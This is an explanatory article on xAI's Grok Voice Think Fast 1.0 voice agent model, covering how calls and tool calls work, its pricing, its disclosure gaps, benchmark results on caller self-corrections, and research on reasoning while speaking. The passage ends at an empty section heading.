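# Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0, xAI's voice agent model of April 2026

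## What is Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0?

Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 (Think Fast 1.0) is an AI model that holds spoken conversations, mainly by phone, and carries out tasks during them. xAI, the company behind the Grok family of AI models, released it on 23 April 2026. The model works out what a caller wants from their speech, sends requests to a business's software and answers aloud. In its announcement, *Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0* (2026), xAI recommended it for customer support, phone sales, appointment booking and restaurant reservations. The company singled out calls that take many steps, where the request is unclear at first and the details must be exactly right, such as a street address that a caller gives quickly and then corrects.

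xAI sells the model to developers through an API, or application programming interface, which lets one company's program use another's over the internet. A page of its developer documentation, *Voice Overview*, contains a short sample program that shows how little a developer has to supply. The program opens a WebSocket, a connection that stays open and carries data in both directions. It sends one settings message with the name of a voice, a list of tools the model may use and some written instructions, which in the sample come to a single sentence about being a helpful customer support agent. From then on the caller's audio streams one way and the model's speech the other.

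Developers also choose which model answers. *xAI Voice Agent (Realtime API)*, a guide from LiteLLM, whose software connects to many companies' models, lists "grok-voice-think-fast-1.0" next to "grok-voice-latest", a label that always points to xAI's newest voice model. That label once pointed to Think Fast 1.0 but has since pointed to later versions, so businesses that wanted to keep using Think Fast 1.0 had to request it by its full name. xAI later shortened the name to "Grok Voice 1.0" in *Introducing Grok Voice 2.0*, its announcement of the next version.

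xAI made two main claims for the model at launch. One was first place on τ-voice, a 2026 test in which voice agents handle 278 simulated customer-service calls. xAI's charts set Think Fast 1.0 against Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, OpenAI's GPT Realtime 1.5 and xAI's own earlier Grok Voice Fast 1.0, on calls to a shop, an airline and a telecom company. The other claim was that the model already answered the sales and support line of Starlink, the satellite internet service, where by xAI's count it settled 70% of support enquiries without a human and sold to one in five callers who asked about buying. The two claims call for different kinds of checking. Outsiders can run τ-voice themselves, and Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently of their makers, did so and got a different score. The Starlink figures come from xAI alone, and Starlink and xAI have the same owner.

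### Two ways to build a voice agent

A voice agent is an AI system that holds a spoken conversation and carries out tasks during it. In the older design, called a cascaded system, speech recognition software turns the caller's words into text, a text model like those behind ordinary chatbots writes a reply, and speech synthesis software reads the reply aloud. Think Fast 1.0 uses the newer design, a single speech-to-speech model that takes in audio and produces audio without separate transcription and synthesis systems.

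Delay is one reason to prefer a single model. Suppose a cascade's recogniser needs 0.3 seconds after the caller stops speaking to finish the transcript, the text model 0.5 seconds to begin its reply and the synthesiser 0.2 seconds to produce the first sound. The caller then waits one second. Engineers can shorten the wait by having the synthesiser start on the first sentence while the text model is still writing the second, but every handover adds some delay. LiveKit's *Introducing the Grok Voice Agent API in partnership with xAI* credits the single-model design with replies in under 700 milliseconds. LiveKit makes software for live audio and sells it alongside xAI's service, and the figure is for the voice model that xAI offered before Think Fast 1.0.

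Tone of voice is the other reason. A speech recogniser transcribes "fine" the same way whether the caller sighs or laughs, so the text model in a cascade can't distinguish the two. A speech-to-speech model receives the audio itself. LiveKit describes xAI's earlier model as responding to such cues and producing its own laughs, whispers and sighs. For a support line, detecting tone probably matters more than producing it, since an agent that detects irritation can change course before the caller demands a human.

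A cascade also passes transcription errors on to its later stages. *Grok Speech to Text and Text to Speech APIs* (2026), in which xAI advertises its own transcription service, shows an unnamed competing system transcribing the Irish name "Oisin MacGiolla Phadraigh" as "Oysen Magilla Fadrig". A text model given that transcript will search the customer records for a person who does not exist. A speech-to-speech model can mishear a name just as badly, but it still has the original sound to work from when the caller objects.

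A cascade, however, is easier to inspect. Each part passes text to the next, so an engineer reviewing a bad call can see whether the error came from the recogniser or the text model, and can replace the weak part without changing the others. A developer can also add a filter that blocks forbidden sentences before they reach the synthesiser. With a speech-to-speech model, the developer can still record and transcribe the call, but the model does not work from that transcript, which may differ from how the model interpreted the caller's words. Some speech-to-speech models also generate text internally as they speak, which makes them somewhat easier to inspect. xAI has not explained whether Think Fast 1.0 does this.

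### Talking on the phone

xAI's product page, *Grok Voice*, describes its voice agents as full-duplex, which means they can speak and listen at the same time, as people do on the phone. This matters most when a caller interrupts. If a full-duplex agent is reading out the wrong address and the caller says "no, the other one", the agent can hear this and stop, while a simpler system would finish the sentence first.

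After detecting an interruption, the agent also has to handle turn-taking, which means deciding when to speak, wait, stop or carry on. Silence is a poor guide, because a caller may pause in the middle of an account number to turn over the bill. An agent that responds after half a second will interrupt the caller, but one that waits two seconds every time will seem slow or broken. Sound is also a poor guide, because callers often make a backchannel, a short noise such as "mm-hmm" that shows they are listening but doesn't mean they want to speak. An agent that stops at each "mm-hmm" can't get through a paragraph. In the sample program in its documentation, xAI leaves turn detection to voice activity detection on its own servers, software that distinguishes speech from silence and background noise.

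The usual measure of speed is time to first audio, the delay between the end of the caller's speech and the first sound of the reply. Callers notice this delay first, but a short one doesn't necessarily mean they get help quickly, because an agent can say "let me check that for you" almost at once and then take several seconds to answer.

The model uses tool calls to do anything beyond talking. A tool call is a structured request to outside software, for example to look up an order or issue a credit. The developer's system carries out the request and returns the result to the model. xAI's documentation page *Voice Agent API* lists ready-made tools for searching the web, the social network X and collections of a developer's own documents. Developers can also add their own functions, which matter most to a business because they connect the model to customer accounts.

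### The company and its earlier voice products

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023. His rocket company SpaceX, which runs Starlink, announced its purchase of xAI on 2 February 2026, in a deal that valued xAI at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). xAI launched Think Fast 1.0 less than three months later and thanked "partners like Starlink" for their close collaboration on the model. Starlink was by then part of the same group, which made it easier for xAI to test the model on real callers but makes Starlink a weaker customer reference than a company that could have bought from anyone.

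The company's name has changed twice since. It was SpaceXAI by 8 July 2026, when Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the release of the text model Grok 4.5. Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026) reports that Musk posted on 4 October that the company would become SpaceXSI, after President Trump had pushed for the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Riley's *Grok Voice 3.0 from SpaceXSI outscores OpenAI and Google* (2026) used the new name ten days later. The first change, at least, was a rebranding, since a footnote in SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) describes SpaceXAI as a trading name of XAI LLC. Web pages about Think Fast 1.0 use any of the three names, depending on when they were last edited.

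Grok could speak long before Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0. In July 2025, at the launch of the text model Grok 4, xAI's researchers demonstrated a voice mode for the Grok app that was more responsive and natural than the existing one. It stumbled over a request for an opera about Diet Coke, according to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025). This voice mode was meant for people chatting with an assistant, where such mistakes do little harm.

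xAI moved into the business market on 17 December 2025 with the *Grok Voice Agent API* (2025), which opened its voice technology to outside developers. xAI said that it had trained the main components itself from scratch, including the voice activity detector, the audio models and the tokenizer, which cuts a stream of sound into units a model can process. The same technology already ran in Grok's mobile apps and in Tesla cars, where drivers used it to plan routes. xAI called Tesla, which Musk also runs, a critical design partner. xAI reported that the service took less than one second on average to produce its first audio, and that it ranked first on Big Bench Audio, a test of reasoning about spoken problems, with results that Artificial Analysis had verified. xAI also made the service compatible with the format of OpenAI's competing Realtime API, so that developers with an agent on OpenAI's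 system could try xAI's without starting over.

On 17 April 2026, six days before releasing Think Fast 1.0, xAI began selling speech-to-text and text-to-speech as separate services. Developers who prefer a cascaded system can build one by putting any text model between the two. In xAI's own comparison, its transcription got 5.0% of words wrong on names, numbers and similar details in phone calls, against 12.0% to 21.3% for three competitors. On telephone speech in general, its error rate was 9.3%, against 9.4% for the closest competitor. xAI said at the time that the services shared their technology with Starlink's customer support. Starlink was therefore using some form of Grok's voice technology before Think Fast 1.0, though xAI did not say which model was then taking the calls.

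### What it cost

xAI charged $0.05 a minute, or $3.00 an hour, according to its documentation, the same rate as for the voice service of December 2025. The announcement describes the model as cost-effective but doesn't give a price. Vercel's *Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0*, a sales page from a company that resells access to AI models, lists the same hourly rate for this model by name and adds $0.004 for each message that the customer's software sends.

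A seven-minute call bought directly from xAI therefore cost 7 × $0.05 = $0.35, and a thousand such calls cost $350. xAI bills by the length of the audio, so a business presumably also pays for the time a caller waits in silence while the agent looks something up. Tool use costs extra, and the business also has to pay for its phone line and for the staff who take over when the agent fails. xAI estimated OpenAI's price in December 2025 at $0.10 a minute or more, which would make the same call cost at least $0.70. This was an estimate because OpenAI charged by units of input and output, not by the minute. xAI's later voice models cost $0.08 a minute, or $0.56 for seven minutes.

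The documentation also lists limits of 100 simultaneous calls per customer team and 120 minutes per session. The session limit will affect almost no one, but the call limit is low for a large call centre on a busy day. The page does not mention whether xAI raises it on request.

### What xAI published about the model, and what it left out

xAI was fairly open about what the model is for. The announcement names the intended uses, claims native support for more than 25 languages and describes the conditions the model should cope with: phone-quality sound, background noise, strong accents and frequent interruptions. It states that the model reasons in the background without slowing its replies. It does not list the languages or give results for each, so a business with callers in Polish or Tagalog would have had to run its own trial.

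xAI has disclosed almost nothing about how the model was built. It calls the model speech-to-speech but has not given its size or any other detail of its architecture, and it has not named the Grok text model, if any, that it is based on. In the documentation, xAI describes it only as "powered by Grok". xAI has disclosed more about its text models. For example, the card for Grok 4.6 places that model in a family at the scale of 1.5 trillion, evidently a count of parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training.

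No public summary of Think Fast 1.0's training data has come to light. European Union law requires the makers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of what they trained on. According to Maynard's *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*, xAI filed its first such summary in July 2026, for Grok 4.5, so none existed for Think Fast 1.0 when it came out. Whether the law required one depends on whether the model counts as general-purpose and whether xAI offered it in the EU. xAI has not publicly addressed either point.

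xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Voice* (2026), dated 29 July, covers the successor model, Grok Voice Think Fast 2.0, rather than Think Fast 1.0. For the newer model, xAI reported more than a million hours of audio, including public speech collections, privately obtained recordings, users' conversations with the model and AI-generated speech. Some of that data dates from as late as June 2026, two months after the release of Think Fast 1.0. The older model may well have been trained on much of the same material, but the summary does not show how much.

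The mention of users' conversations seems to conflict with xAI's promise in its documentation that it never stores audio from its voice APIs or uses it for training. Both can be true if the recordings came from people using the Grok app and not from the customers of businesses, but xAI does not say so explicitly. According to Hattingh, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, xAI has also gone to court to challenge a California law on disclosing training data, arguing that the law would force it to give away trade secrets.

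The most serious gap in the public information is safety testing. xAI writes on its *Trust & Safety* page that it publishes a detailed model card for each of its "frontier models", meaning its most advanced ones. A model card describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. No card for Think Fast 1.0 appears to be public, and the announcement contains no safety results. xAI may not class voice models as frontier models, although it called this one its flagship.

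xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), published about two weeks before the voice release, covers a text model and is no substitute for safety tests of Think Fast 1.0. It describes how xAI trained Grok 4.20 to refuse harmful requests and then tested it on single written messages in several languages. Even if Think Fast 1.0 descends from that model, which xAI has not said, those tests don't cover phone calls, which run over many turns and in which the caller can plead or shout and the model may be able to change an account. OpenAI has published safety tests specific to voice. For the card of a later rival, *GPT-Live*, it took difficult examples from real voice conversations, had the new models respond and compared the safety of their answers with those of the models they replaced. Nothing comparable is available for Think Fast 1.0, which by xAI's account was granting service credits and ordering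 replacement hardware for Starlink customers on the day of its release.

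## What happens during a call, from the caller's words to a changed account?

Suppose a customer phones their internet provider to ask for a credit after an outage, and Think Fast 1.0 answers. The call passes through systems belonging to the phone company, xAI and the provider before the credit reaches the bill. xAI's *Speech to Speech API*, a page of developer documentation from July 2026, describes most of the steps. Think Fast 1.0 was still xAI's flagship voice model at that time.

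### From the phone line to the model

The call begins on the ordinary phone network. A trunking provider converts it into internet traffic and forwards it using SIP, a protocol for internet calls. OpenAI's *Realtime API with SIP* explains both terms, and xAI's *SIP Phone Calls* gives the steps on xAI's side. The business registers its phone number with xAI in advance. When a customer dials it, xAI sends the business's server a signed notice with the caller's number and an identifier for the call. The server checks the signature, opens a WebSocket connection for that call and sends its settings. xAI then passes the caller's audio to the model and plays the model's speech back to the caller.

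xAI added its page on SIP calls in late June 2026, according to Tech Dev Notes' *xAI Docs release notes (2026-06-27)* (2026), a log of changes to the documentation. Businesses could connect phone lines before then, since xAI's main voice page already had examples for phone companies such as Twilio, but some details may have been different in April.

Besides the instructions, voice and tools, a developer can supply up to 100 key terms, such as product names, for the transcription to favour. The developer can also turn off the model's reasoning, which is on by default. Another setting corrects mispronounced brand names by replacing a word in the model's output with a phonetic spelling. xAI says the replacement happens "before text-to-speech", so the caller hears the corrected pronunciation while the transcript keeps the original spelling.

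That detail suggests that the model writes its reply as text and that a separate step turns the text into sound. If so, the output half is closer to a cascaded system than the label "speech-to-speech" implies. xAI has not confirmed this.

### Detecting when the caller has finished

Developers can adjust the voice activity detection on xAI's servers. One setting controls how loud a sound must be to count as speech. Another keeps a third of a second of audio from before the detected start of speech, so the first consonant isn't lost. Developers can also set how long the caller must be silent before the agent takes its turn.

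xAI's documentation gives no default for the length of silence. Agora's *xAI Grok*, a guide from a company whose software connects to xAI's voice service, uses 900 milliseconds in its sample settings. With that value, a caller who pauses for a full second loses the turn, and every reply comes at least 0.9 seconds after the caller stops. By October 2026 xAI had removed all three settings from the list in xAI's *Speech to Speech*, the version of the page that covers Grok Voice 3.0.

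If the caller talks over the agent, xAI's servers automatically stop the reply, but the model may already have generated more speech than the caller has heard. *Realtime Speech to Speech*, xAI's reference list of the messages that the business's software and xAI's servers can exchange, includes one in which the software reports how many milliseconds of the reply it played. xAI then deletes the rest from the model's record of the conversation. Otherwise, the agent might continue as if the caller had heard a price or condition that was never played.

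Callers can also use the keypad, which avoids mishearing but only works for numbers. xAI collects the digits and gives them to the model as text when the caller presses the hash key, pauses for 2.5 seconds or starts to speak.

### What a tool call looks like

To issue the credit, the agent needs a tool. The developer defines it in the settings at the start of the call. In xAI's format, a definition for an invented tool called `issue_credit` could look like this:

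```json
{
  "type": "function",
  "name": "issue_credit",
  "description": "Add a credit to the next bill after an outage",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "account_id": {"type": "string"},
      "amount": {"type": "number", "description": "US dollars"}
    },
    "required": ["account_id", "amount"]
  }
}
```

The definition does not contain the program that issues credits. It gives the model the tool's name, its purpose and the details it needs. Once the caller has given an account number and accepted a credit of $15, the model generates a tool call, which reaches the business's server as a message:

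```json
{
  "type": "response.function_call_arguments.done",
  "call_id": "call_001",
  "name": "issue_credit",
  "arguments": "{\"account_id\": \"48213\", \"amount\": 15}"
}
```

The business's software runs its own function with these values. It sends back the result with the same `call_id`, so the model can match it to the function call, and then requests a new reply. The model tells the caller that the credit will appear on the next bill.

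The model sometimes issues several tool calls at once, for example to check for an outage and look up the customer's plan. The software must return every result before it requests a reply, or the model will answer with only part of the information. A result may also come back while the model is still saying "let me add that for you." xAI advises developers to wait until that sentence has finished playing, so the caller doesn't hear two pieces of speech at once.

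### What the model decides and what the business decides

The model chooses whether to call a tool, which one, what values to fill in and what to tell the caller, while the business decides which tools exist and what happens when one is called. In the example, the model has only the caller's word that account 48213 is theirs, unless the business gives it a way to check. The business's software can compare the account with the caller's verified identity, confirm that there was an outage and reject any credit above, say, $20. If it rejects a credit, the model receives the refusal as the tool's result and has to explain it to the caller. Even a persuasive caller can't get past such a limit, because the software enforces it and the caller talks only to the model.

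Written instructions are a weaker control. xAI's *Prompting Guide*, last updated in August 2026, after the next model came out, recommends that agents look things up without asking but get the caller's agreement before a refund, booking or cancellation. It also suggests transferring the caller after two failed attempts with a tool on the same task, or as soon as the caller asks for a human. The model will usually follow such rules, but nothing forces it to. A business that needs a rule to hold every time has to build it into its own software, which is the last place to stop a wrong credit.

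Developers can bypass the model for sentences that must be spoken word for word, such as "This call is being recorded". They send the exact text, and xAI's speech synthesis reads it aloud. They can also make the sentence uninterruptible, so that xAI discards anything the caller says while it plays.

Some tools bypass the business's call-handling software. xAI runs its ready-made search tools and can connect directly to a tool server that uses the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking AI models to outside software. Connecting directly saves the developer work. Developers can limit which of the server's tools the agent may use, but the server has to do any other checks on what the agent may do.

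### xAI's address demonstration

xAI's launch announcement includes a demonstration in which a caller changes an address twice while giving it. The Daily Pac's *xAI Launches grok-voice-think-fast-1.0* (2026), a blog's copy of an article from the news site MarkTechPost, gives the words. The caller starts with "1410, uh wait, 1450 Page Mill Street" and then adds "Actually no sorry, that's Page Mill Road". The model calls a tool named `search_address` with the query "1450 Page Mill Rd". The tool returns the address in a standard form, and the model reads it back with its location for the caller to confirm.

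Even a perfect transcript would contain two house numbers and two street names, so the model has to determine which ones the caller means. It has to treat "uh wait" and "Actually no sorry" as signs that the caller is retracting something, and then work out how much. The last correction replaces "Street" but keeps the house number, which the caller doesn't repeat.

The lookup and the read-back catch different mistakes. If the model had searched for "Page Mill Street", the address tool might have found nothing, or might have corrected "Street" to "Road". If the model had kept 1410, the lookup would have exposed the error only if no building had that number. Otherwise the caller would have had to notice the wrong number in the read-back.

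The demonstration shows that the model can handle a double correction, but not how often it does. xAI chose the example, and the street name in it is an easy one. According to The Real Deal's *Elon Musk grows xAI offices in Palo Alto* (2026), 1450 Page Mill Road is the address of xAI's first office in Palo Alto, so the model has probably seen "Page Mill Road" far more often in training than the street names most callers will give.

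### Why names and account numbers are hard

Phone audio in the common format that xAI accepts has 8,000 samples a second, compared with 24,000 in xAI's default setting. A digital recording can only carry frequencies up to half its sampling rate, so this format loses everything above 4,000 hertz. Much of the hiss that distinguishes "s" from "f" is above that, which is why people on the phone say "F for Frank". The letters B, D, P, T and V are also easy to confuse because they share a vowel and differ only in a brief consonant. In an ordinary sentence, the other words help a listener work out what the speaker meant, but a misheard character in an account number can't be worked out from the characters around it.

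Small error rates also add up over a long code. If a model gets each character right 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets a ten-character account number right 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90% of the time, so about one caller in ten would start with a wrong number. Such errors do the most harm early in a call, when the agent needs the details to find the account and check the caller's identity, a step where agents also fail in τ-voice.

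A lookup catches most misheard account numbers. If a company randomly assigns ten-digit numbers to five million customers, only one in 2,000 possible numbers is in use, so a misheard number will nearly always return "not found" and the agent can ask again. A lookup is less useful for names, since a misheard "Martin" may well match another customer called "Marten". It can't check a new customer's email address, because there is no record to compare it with.

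For these the agent has to read the details back. xAI tells developers to have the agent speak codes one character at a time and ask for confirmation. If the caller corrects a code, xAI wants the agent to read the new version back before going on, because a correction can introduce a new mistake. Spelling everything out would make calls tedious. The *Prompting guide* from Phonic, another maker of voice agents, describes a model that by default spells things out only when confirming something easily misheard. Read-back also travels over the same poor line, so the caller can mishear "D" as "B" just as the model can. The caller may also agree without listening.

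OpenAI's *Voice prompting* also lists capturing names and codes exactly among the things developers should tune when they use the company's stronger voice model. xAI claims that Think Fast 1.0 can take down email addresses, names and account numbers even from fast or strongly accented speech. It published error rates for its separate transcription service, but none for the voice model on this task.

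### How often voice agents miss a correction

The best public evidence on self-corrections comes from *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (2026). Lin, Chen and colleagues, from National Taiwan University and the chip maker NVIDIA, tested six systems on 100 recordings of 12 people making requests in natural speech, with pauses, false starts and changes of mind. Many requests needed a chain of tool calls, such as finding a flight and then booking it. A system passed a task only if it called exactly the right tools with every detail correct.

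One of the six was a Grok model. The April 2026 paper identifies it as the model in xAI's Grok Voice Agent API of December 2025, so it was not Think Fast 1.0. The table shows the share of tasks each system passed.

| System | All tasks | Tasks with a self-correction | Hardest tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Realtime 1.5 | 60% | 59% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 54% | 35% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, live audio version | 49% | 47% | 27% |
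| Cascaded system | 45% | 18% | 23% |
| Grok, December 2025 service | 43% | 29% | 20% |
| Ultravox v0.7 | 41% | 35% | 27% |

The self-correction scores rest on very few recordings. Lin and colleagues count 21 such scenarios, but their published scores fit a total of 17 (Grok's 29.4% is 5 out of 17), so a single recording moves a score by about six points. The gap between Grok and Ultravox could easily be chance, but the gap between GPT Realtime 1.5 (10 out of 17) and the cascaded system (3 out of 17) is less likely to be. Lin and colleagues attribute the cascaded system's poor result to its speech recogniser, which may finalise the first version of a request before the correction arrives, so the text model never receives the change.

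Grok could handle chained tool calls when the request was clear. One speaker asked in a single request for a currency conversion, a change to a credit card's automatic payments and a check of the card's benefits. Grok and three other systems completed all three correctly. Across the hardest tasks, which combined several steps with conflicting requirements, Grok passed one in five, the lowest score of the six systems.

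Grok also stood out for calling tools early. It did so before the speaker had finished in 41.6% of cases, compared with 10.8% for GPT Realtime 1.5, and usually stayed silent while the person kept talking. This saves time when the request doesn't change, but in one recording the speaker changed a flight request, replacing Rome with Milan and 1 June with 3 June. Grok made its first tool call about two and a half seconds before the speaker finished and got the details wrong. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live also called early and searched for Rome, and only GPT Realtime 1.5 got full marks.

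An early search does little damage, because the agent can search again. An early booking or credit is harder to undo, so it makes sense to confirm before any tool call that changes something. It is not publicly known whether Think Fast 1.0 acts as early as its predecessor. Its background reasoning might help it wait for a correction, but xAI has not published a test of that.

These systems could do better or worse on real calls than they did in this test. Most speakers used the built-in microphones of everyday devices, so the systems did not have to handle the narrower frequency range of a phone line. But each recording ended with 30 seconds of background noise, so nobody could answer a question. An agent that asked "Milan, on 3 June?" and waited for a yes before booking would have failed the task, although on a real call that question would let it catch a mistake.

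## How can the model reason while it speaks?

AI models do better on hard questions if they first work through them in reasoning tokens, units of text that a model generates but does not speak. Generating these tokens takes time. In a text chat the user can see that the model is still working, but a caller hears only silence and after a few seconds may think the line has dropped. The OpenAI engineers Uberti and Malkani write in *Continuous voice interaction with GPT‑Live* that people in conversation respond to each other within a fraction of a second and that a late reply feels sluggish.

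In *STITCH*, Chiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained one version of a research speech model to answer at once and another to reason in full before speaking, then gave both the same spoken school maths problems. The version that reasoned first got 65% right, compared with 36% for the other. But its reasoning took 360 tokens per problem on average, which meant 4.5 seconds of silence at the model's speed of about 80 tokens a second.

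### xAI's claim

xAI says that Think Fast 1.0 avoids this delay. In the launch announcement, xAI promised "zero added latency" and explained that the model reasons in the background "with no impact on response latency". It was more specific when it announced Grok Voice 2.0. There xAI wrote that its voice models "reason through queries while speaking", and called this a unique characteristic. The idea was not new, since Chiang and colleagues had published a way of doing it in July 2025, nine months before Think Fast 1.0 came out.

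xAI has not published its own method. The setting with which developers can turn the reasoning off has only two values, "high" and "none". It existed by 19 June 2026, when xAI changed how developers write it, according to Tech Dev Notes' *xAI Docs* (2026). Research on other models offers an analogy for what may happen inside Think Fast 1.0, but xAI may do it differently.

### Reasoning during playback

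The model can reason while it speaks because speech takes longer to play than to generate. Suppose each sentence of a reply lasts three seconds and takes the model one second to generate. While the caller listens to one sentence, the model can generate the next in one second and reason for the other two.

| Time since the caller stopped | What the caller hears | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
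| 0–1 s | Silence | Generates sentence 1 |
| 1–3 s | Sentence 1 | Reasons |
| 3–4 s | Sentence 1 | Generates sentence 2 |
| 4–6 s | Sentence 2 | Reasons |
| 6–7 s | Sentence 2 | Generates sentence 3 |

By the time sentence 3 starts, the model has reasoned for four seconds, and the caller has heard only one second of silence. But if one stretch of reasoning took 2.5 seconds, the caller would hear a half-second gap between sentences.

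Chiang and colleagues built their system this way, with shorter pieces. Each piece of audio lasts about two seconds, long enough for their model to generate 160 tokens. The next piece of speech needs 39, which leaves at most 121 for reasoning, and the researchers used 100. They tested one version that generates the first 100 reasoning tokens before it speaks and another that starts speaking before it reasons.

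| Method | Wait before the first audio | School maths problems | Average of five maths tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 0.5 s | 36% | 63% |
| All reasoning before speaking | 5.0 s | 65% | 79% |
| Alternating, reasoning first | 1.7 s | 59% | 79% |
| Alternating, speaking first | 0.5 s | 57% | 78% |

The waits here are calculated from the token counts for the school maths problems. They leave out the time needed to process the question and turn the tokens into sound, which would make every wait longer.

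The version that speaks first kept most of the benefit of reasoning and started speaking as quickly as the model that didn't reason. Three people who compared the two on 100 questions found them equally responsive. On the school maths problems, the hardest of the five tests, it scored eight points lower than the version that did all its reasoning before speaking. This was a small research model answering maths questions without tools or a phone line, so the figures can't be applied to Think Fast 1.0.

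The method could work for Think Fast 1.0 if the model writes its reply as text first, as xAI's pronunciation setting suggests it does. Text is quick to generate, so the model would have plenty of spare time to reason while its speech plays.

Other researchers use two models or two parts of one system. In *Mind-Paced Speaking* (2025), one "brain" reasons and passes its thoughts in segments to another, which speaks. In *Spoken Language Models that Think Aloud* (Ao, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a small model makes short remarks about the task while the main model reasons. The small model generates another remark if they run out before the reasoning is done. If the reasoning finishes early, the system lets the current remark finish and cancels the rest. The system also adds the remarks to the main model's reasoning, so that the final answer fits what the user has already heard.

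### Reasoning while the caller talks

A model can also start reasoning before the caller has finished speaking. *SHANKS* (2025) describes a system that divides incoming speech into chunks and reasons about each one while the user speaks the next. It successfully completed 56.9% of its tool calls before the user stopped talking. The model in *Can Speech LLMs Think while Listening?* (2025) decides when to begin by estimating how complete the question is. Together with training that shortened its reasoning, this cut the delay by 70% without a significant loss of accuracy. In *The Silent Thought* (2026), Wu, Zhang and colleagues describe a model that carries an internal numerical state forward from step to step as the user talks, rather than reasoning in words, which adds no delay.

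Reasoning that starts before the caller finishes may be wasted if the caller then makes a correction, as in xAI's address demonstration. xAI has described reasoning while the model speaks, but not while it listens. In the test by Lin and colleagues, xAI's December 2025 model sent many tool calls before the speaker had finished, but it may have treated pauses as the end of the request.

### The first words come before the reasoning is finished

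A model that speaks before it reasons has to choose its opening words without knowing what it will conclude. Chiang and colleagues found that their model usually opened by rephrasing the question, which needs no reasoning and doesn't commit it to an answer. A support agent can do the same by saying "You'd like a credit for Tuesday's outage". "Sure, I can credit that" is riskier, because the model may work out two seconds later that the outage was too short to qualify. It then has to take back the promise or, worse, credit an outage that doesn't qualify.

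Du, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking-while-speaking*, tried to train a model to avoid such problems. The model, built at Huawei, alternates between reasoning and speaking. They scored its replies for fluency, giving zero to any reply whose parts contradicted each other, such as one that gave a total loss of 48 units and later a net loss of 32 without explaining the difference. Training rewarded correct answers that read as one continuous reply, and separately rewarded keeping each stretch of reasoning near a target length. The second reward fell to zero if a stretch was 50% longer than the target, because the speech might end before the reasoning was done. The finished model scored 13% better on maths and logic tests than one that gave quick answers, and it started speaking just as promptly.

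Reasoning while speaking is harder when the answer is short. A caller who asks "Is my router still under warranty?" wants a yes or no, which takes half a second to say and leaves almost no time to reason. Chiang and colleagues removed training examples in which the reasoning outlasted the reply, so their results provide little evidence about such questions. An agent can pad the answer, guess, or stay silent while it reasons.

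Reasoning also delays tool calls, so the caller waits longer for an answer even if the agent speaks while it reasons. The model can't look up an account until it has decided which tool to use and what to enter. Suppose the agent takes two seconds to say "Let me check that for you" and spends the first 1.5 seconds working out the tool call. If the lookup then takes two seconds, the result arrives 3.5 seconds after the agent began to speak, and the caller hears 1.5 seconds of silence.

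xAI's announcement of Grok Voice 2.0 suggests that this happened with Think Fast 1.0. According to xAI, the newer model typically uses only 0.4 times as many reasoning tokens per response, which makes its tool calls "snappier", so that they usually run before the agent's first sentence ends. In the example, cutting the reasoning to 0.4 times its length would shorten it from 1.5 to 0.6 seconds and the silence by the same 0.9 seconds. "Zero added latency" can therefore be true, at most, of the first sound the caller hears.

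### How long the first sound took

Artificial Analysis (2026) published times to first audio for Think Fast 1.0 and its competitors on 23 June 2026.

| Model | Time to first audio |
|---|---|
| Deepslate Opal | 0.44 s |
| GPT Realtime 1.5 | 0.82 s |
| Think Fast 1.0 | 1.25 s |
| GPT Realtime 2, high reasoning | 2.33 s |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, high reasoning | 2.98 s |

Think Fast 1.0 began its replies about a second sooner than GPT Realtime 2 and 1.7 seconds sooner than Gemini, when those two models were set to high reasoning. It was slower than GPT Realtime 1.5, an older OpenAI model that probably did little or no reasoning. These times support the claim that Think Fast 1.0 was quick for a model that reasons.

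To show that Think Fast 1.0's reasoning added no delay, a tester would have had to ask it the same questions with the reasoning setting on "high" and then on "none", and compare the response times. No such test appears to be public, and it may be too late to run one, because by November 2026 xAI had dropped the model from the list in its documentation. The test could still be run on Grok Voice 3.0, which has the same setting.

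Both competitors were also tested with less reasoning. GPT Realtime 2 took 1.12 seconds at its lowest setting, according to *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, so high reasoning added 1.2 seconds. Artificial Analysis' *语音到语音 AI 模型与服务商排行榜*, the Chinese edition of its leaderboard, lists Gemini at 0.96 seconds on the lowest setting and 2.99 on the high one. Think Fast 1.0, presumably tested with its reasoning on, took only slightly longer than these models did at their lowest settings. This is the best evidence for xAI's claim, but it is indirect, because Think Fast 1.0 might have started sooner without reasoning. xAI says its voice service of December 2025 took less than a second on average.

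By November the same leaderboard listed GPT Realtime 2 at 1.14 seconds with high reasoning, less than half its June figure and slightly faster than Think Fast 1.0 had been. The leaderboard includes no explanation for the drop. OpenAI may have made the model faster, or the model may have started speaking before it finished reasoning.

Time to first audio can't distinguish between these explanations. Artificial Analysis's *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology* defines this metric as the average number of seconds a model takes to generate its first piece of audio, whatever that audio contains.

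The test uses the 1,000 questions in Big Bench Audio, spoken by synthetic voices. One requires the model to count the fruit in a long list. The model does not have to look anything up or cope with a poor phone line. The definition is also unclear about whether the time includes the silence a system waits for before deciding that the caller has finished. The DeepLearning.AI article suggests that live conversation benefits from delays below half a second. Of the five models in the June table, only Deepslate Opal, made by a smaller company, had a delay that short.

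### OpenAI's adjustable reasoning

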